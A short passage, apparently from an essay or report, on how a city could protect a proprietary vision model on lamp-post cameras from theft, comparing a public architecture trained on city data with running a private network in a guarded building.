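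None of this would reliably stop someone who takes a camera home and opens it, even if the camera had tamper sensors. The most reliable choice is to run a public architecture on the lamp posts, trained on the city's own data, so that there is no private design to steal. If only a private design is accurate enough, the city could send the images to a guarded building and run the network there. The city would then have to pay for the connection, accept some delay, and protect the images on the way.
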